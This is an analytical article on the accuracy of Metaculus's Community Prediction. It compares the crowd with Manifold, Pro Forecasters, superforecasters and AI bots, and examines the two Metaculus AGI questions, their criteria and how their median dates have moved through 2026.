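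Forecasts for 2025 did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of an earlier survey. The median respondent expected AI to score 40% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

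In August 2025, Todd expected a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Well-informed forecasts of the same benchmark can evidently differ a great deal, so other groups' errors are a poor guide to how far off the Metaculus crowd was.

### Manifold, superforecasters and Pros

Average scores from different sites can't show which site forecasts better, because the sites ask different questions. A fair comparison needs forecasts made on the same questions at about the same time.

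In 2023 a Metaculus employee compared the Community Prediction with Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, on 64 yes-or-no questions that both sites had asked. Metaculus had the better average Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The employee hadn't picked the questions at random, and the Metaculus versions usually had many more forecasters. The result is encouraging for Metaculus, but its lead may come more from having larger crowds than from using a median instead of a market.

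The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly contest with Metaculus that avoids another problem, the advantage of more recent forecasts. Under the rules in the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), Metaculus took a snapshot of everyone's forecasts on 17 January, and later updates don't affect the ranking. A Community Prediction from the same snapshot would have no timing advantage over the entrants' forecasts. The 2026 ranking can't be calculated until the year's outcomes are known.

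No large published study appears to have compared the Community Prediction with superforecasters on the same resolved questions. Both have good records, but on different questions and under different scoring rules.

Pro Forecasters can be compared with the Community Prediction on a common scale, because Metaculus's leaderboard of AI models also includes both. In May 2026 the Pros were on top, followed by the Community Prediction, with the best off-the-shelf models close behind it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best model trailed the Pros by about 16 points, so the Pros' lead over the Community Prediction was probably somewhat less than that. Their lead is unsurprising, since the Pros are paid forecasters with strong records and anyone can contribute to the Community Prediction.

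### AI forecasters

The most direct comparison between AI and the Metaculus crowd used 177 questions that had already resolved. The AI system's Brier score was 0.0934, and the crowd's was 0.0952. But the AI was ahead only after Platt scaling, which the researchers didn't apply to the crowd. Articles published after the outcomes may also have leaked into the AI's research. An informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed.

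Tests on questions that are still open avoid this leakage. In Metaculus's tournaments, a team of ten Pros competes with a team of the ten best bots. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' answers. These are the bot team's average scores, where zero would be a tie:

| Tournament | Bot team against Pros |
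| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*AI forecasting in 2026*, which covers results up to May 2026, concluded from the first four tournaments that Pros were still well ahead. The last two tournaments weakened that conclusion. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was not close to statistically significant (p = 0.935). Pros also lost ground in the individual rankings, taking nine of the top ten places in spring but six in summer, though they still held the first four.

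How well bots do against Pros depends a lot on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros. Most of the bots people have built do not match a Pro team.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, shows a similar gap between specialized and ordinary systems. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd among 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is a less impressive result. Humans won the first two places, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts, and a specialized bot from the company Preseen came third.

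By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human on 621. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, counted five bots in the top ten (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites The Economist's September report on the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. A single Cup has too few questions to separate forecasters this close. The tournaments against the Pros are stronger evidence, and they suggest a tie between the bots and the Pros.

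ForecastBench, a benchmark unconnected with Metaculus, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, has disputed such comparisons. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions resolved so far favor short-term topics with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is reasonable and also applies to the Metaculus tournaments.

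None of these contests tested the Community Prediction directly. But if the Pros were more accurate than it in May and the best bots matched the Pros by summer, a team of the best bots is probably more accurate than the Community Prediction on questions that resolve within a few months.

Another part of ForecastBench takes questions from Metaculus and several prediction markets and compares AI systems' forecasts with the crowd forecast or market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 such forecasts, found that 442 of 527 AI entries did significantly worse than the crowd or market. After correction for the many comparisons, none did significantly better. Many of the entries are old or simple systems, and the results mix Metaculus with other sites, so they don't rule out a lead for the best bots. But they suggest that a good crowd forecast is still hard to beat by a clear margin.

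Alexander makes an exception for forecasts of AI progress, which both the best human forecasters and the best bots have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

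## The Community Prediction as an estimate of when AGI will arrive

When people cite Metaculus's date for AGI, they mean the Community Prediction on one of two questions, whose medians have been anywhere from three to about fifteen years apart. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January of that year (the weak question), and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed on 23 August (the general question). Each asks when somebody will publicly announce a single AI system that can pass four tests, so a secret system doesn't count.

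### What would count

The weak question's tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The system has to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
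- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The general question's tests only have to be possible for some humans:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions;
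- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to do everything on the Metaculus question's list, so a chatbot bundled with a separate game-playing program would not qualify.

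Neither list describes what most people mean by AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the general question could be both too strict and too lenient. The robotics test may make it too strict, because an AI might do most remote jobs before it can build a model car. But nothing on the list requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

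The weak question is even further from what people usually mean by AGI. In April 2022 a commenter on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) warned that the question's four tasks were "already almost solved" and wouldn't be enough to automate all human work.

More than four years later, no AI system has met the criteria to Metaculus's satisfaction. The difficulty of the math test is hardly the obstacle, since Todd reports that by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on the far harder FrontierMath problems. But the criteria also limit how many SAT exams can be in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten. The pronoun test shouldn't be difficult for current models either.

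That leaves the Turing test and the video game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. The traditional final had four rounds, in which each of four judges questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed to a study in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes.

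The contest ended after 2019. Metaculus had a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which its administrators eventually ruled Ambiguous. The weak question is less likely to be ruled Ambiguous because it accepts a test "of the type", but somebody still has to organize one.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* attributed the delay on the video game to the 100-hour limit and the requirement that the same system do everything. In late 2026, the Turing test, the game and the single-system rule are probably all still unmet. AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt that combination, so the announcement could come well after the abilities exist.

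### How the medians have moved

The quartiles are in brackets where Metaculus's pages give them. The earlier medians come from a 2023 news article in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and from a report by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar on a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Date | Weak question | General question | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
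| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Jan 2025 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | | Metaculus |
| Feb 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| Jul 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
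| Jun 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |
| 6 Dec 2026 | | Apr 2030 | Metaculus |

Both medians fell by decades between 2020 and 2023, but not steadily. According to another comment on Leong's post, the median was 2032 in August 2020 and had risen to 2047 by October 2021. Leong doesn't name the question in the post, but the figures fit the weak one.

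Both medians moved later in 2025 and early 2026, and since June 2026 they have moved earlier again. The general question's median is now almost exactly where it was 22 months ago, in February 2025, so the crowd's expected wait for general AI has fallen from about five years to a little over three.

One possible complication is that Metaculus may have shortened the range of dates forecasters can choose from. In February 2025, the general question's range ran to December 2199. A March 2026 copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows a scale from 2020 to 2079, but it's unclear from the labels alone whether Metaculus shortened the range or only cropped the display.

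The shorter scale can't explain much of the median's movement. If Metaculus had moved all probability after 2079 into a single "later" category, the median would not have changed. If it had deleted that probability and rescaled the rest, the median would have moved earlier, but deleting 5% of the February 2025 distribution, for example, would have moved it by only about four months. The median instead rose by three years that year, and its recent fall came after the shorter scale had appeared.

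### How people cite the two questions

80,000 Hours uses the general question and describes its main weaknesses. It reports that, as of February 2026, the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. It leaves out the upper quartile, which was around 2041 in June, so readers don't learn how late the crowd thinks AGI might arrive.

The Decoder distinguishes the two questions in its text, but its headline presents the weak question's date as a prediction of "human-like AI". It doesn't report the spread of forecasts for either question. It also says the robotics test involves assembling a car, when the task is to assemble a scale model of one.

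PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, correctly labels the figure in its *Timelines to AGI* as the estimate for weak AGI. But the page is about AGI and superintelligence, and it gives only the 50% date, 2027.

Longterm Wiki seems to have mixed up the two questions. Its overview of AGI forecasts gives Metaculus's median as November 2027, which fits the weak question, and then says that the forecast has dropped from 50 years away to 5 since 2020, which fits the general one.

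A subtler problem arises when a chart combines Metaculus with forecasts of different events. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows approximate ranges, but it plots Metaculus among predictions of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters, and it is for Metaculus, since neither Metaculus question mentions cost or jobs.

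80,000 Hours makes a similar mistake when it says that two other groups of forecasters used the Metaculus definition. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records, predicted when an AI could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used a different definition, and the difference is useful.

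### Superforecasters and experts give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The tournament's question about advanced AI kept the general question's two-hour Turing test, knowledge exam and programming problems, but replaced assembling a model car with playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The tournament's tests are probably easier, because a system can pass them without a robot.

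The superforecasters' median was nevertheless 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. On 31 October 2022, the day forecasting ended, the Metaculus crowd's median for its own list was 2040. The superforecasters' median was 20 years later than the crowd's, even though their target looks easier. The wording can't explain that, so the difference has to come from who answered and how they went about it. However, only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question.

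The definition of AGI can still matter a great deal. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as either cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound transformation of the economy. Their 50% date for passing the four tests was 2060. The survey included more people and offered no reward for accuracy, but those differences are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anybody who reads the Metaculus date as the date when AI replaces workers is probably making a serious mistake.

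The same institute collected a newer set of dates by surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter standard. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as the human labor. The forecast is for when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

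The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' was 2047. People often quote these dates without that assumption. The experts' overall probability is only about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches 50% around 2057. In June 2026 the Metaculus forecast was February 2033, more than 20 years before 2057, but part of that gap must reflect the easier tests.

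### Who answers, and when they get a score

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and the tournament results fit this. People who choose to forecast AGI without pay probably expect it fairly soon, since otherwise they would spend their time on something else.

People interested in AI also know more about it, and the groups with later dates have underestimated recent progress. LEAP's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. This makes the 2050 date seem too late, but it doesn't show that 2030 is right, since a benchmark result in 2026 is weak evidence about progress on robots or two-hour Turing tests.

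Another objection is that the score may come decades after the forecast. A person who expects AGI in 2100 will probably never receive a score, and one who wrongly predicts 2027 loses nothing until the question resolves. This objection was strong in 2020, when the medians were decades away. It is less strong now, particularly for the weak question, where the crowd puts half its probability before September 2027.

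The forecasts aren't always consistent with each other, which suggests that many people put limited effort into them. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives July 2030, three years before the median for general AI, which is supposedly easier to achieve than superintelligence. A commenter on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) noticed a similar mismatch in March 2023.

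By October 2026 the gap had shrunk to ten months. The earlier three-year gap in the wrong direction is hard to defend, even though medians from separate questions don't have to be exactly consistent and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,900 for the one about general AI.

### Old forecasts

Automatic withdrawal has almost no effect on these questions. The default limit is 10% of a question's lifetime, which is about 18 years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2199. Even if the general question now ends in 2079, its limit is about six years.

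The recency weights are the main reason old forecasts have little influence. With 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 58 or so hold half the weight, and the oldest thousand together hold less than 0.001%. A forecast last updated in 2020 therefore has practically no influence. The drawback is that the 1,900 forecasts are equivalent to only about 170 equally weighted ones.

Even fairly recent forecasts can go out of date, though. When a month passes without AGI, the probability that people had put on that month stays there until they update their forecasts. On 26 October 2026, the weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so more than a quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed.

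Some of those forecasters may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that the administrators will backdate the answer. If the rest hadn't updated their forecasts, the displayed median was too early. Removing all the probability on dates that had already passed would move the median from September 2027 to the second half of 2028. The general question had little of this problem, because its lower quartile was still in 2028.

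### Does the crowd react too slowly?

In April 2022 the weak question's median fell by about six years after a burst of AI papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, mocked the forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions". In May DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could both chat and play games, and the median fell again. Yudkowsky wrote that this news hadn't changed his own view at all.

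The complaint rests on a sound principle. If forecasters expect next year's evidence to move their estimates earlier, they should move them earlier today.

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky had never published a probability distribution that anybody could score. Yudkowsky replied that the April remark had implied a further fall within three years, and that the fall came a month later. Another commenter, artifex, answered that the median was so volatile that most Metaculus users would have predicted a five-year drop at some point within three years. The general question's median soon showed this volatility when it rose from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September.

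David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, defended the reaction to Gato. Johnston had doubted that anybody would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system. After Gato combined them, Johnston's forecast moved from 2034 to 2026. This was a sensible response to the resolution criteria, even if Gato showed little new about AI in general.

It is also unclear how many forecasters changed their minds. In the month before the April drop, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 70 newcomers would have held about 87% of the weight. Newcomers who predicted earlier dates could have caused the whole drop.

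Later readings show that the median doesn't always fall. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) tracked the weak question's median as it fell from November 2032 on 19 April 2022 to January 2029 two months later and October 2027 in December. In March 2023 a reader of Leong's second post fitted a straight line to the general question's history and found that the median was dropping by 5.5 years per year. That trend implied that AGI would arrive in October 2025, and a line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onward implied October 2023. But the weak question's median didn't keep falling, and in October 2026 it was later than it had been in spring 2023.

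The better evidence that the Community Prediction updates slowly comes from 2026. FutureSearch found that every researcher on its chart who updated between January and April moved to an earlier date. The Metaculus median for general AI was 2033 in February, September 2032 in mid-March and February 2033 in June. It did fall by more than two years, but only between June and October. The robotics test, which involves assembling a model car, may justify some of the delay, since progress in software alone isn't enough to pass it. But the weak question involves no robots, and its median also moved later between October 2025 and June 2026, then moved earlier by nearly ten months over the next four months.
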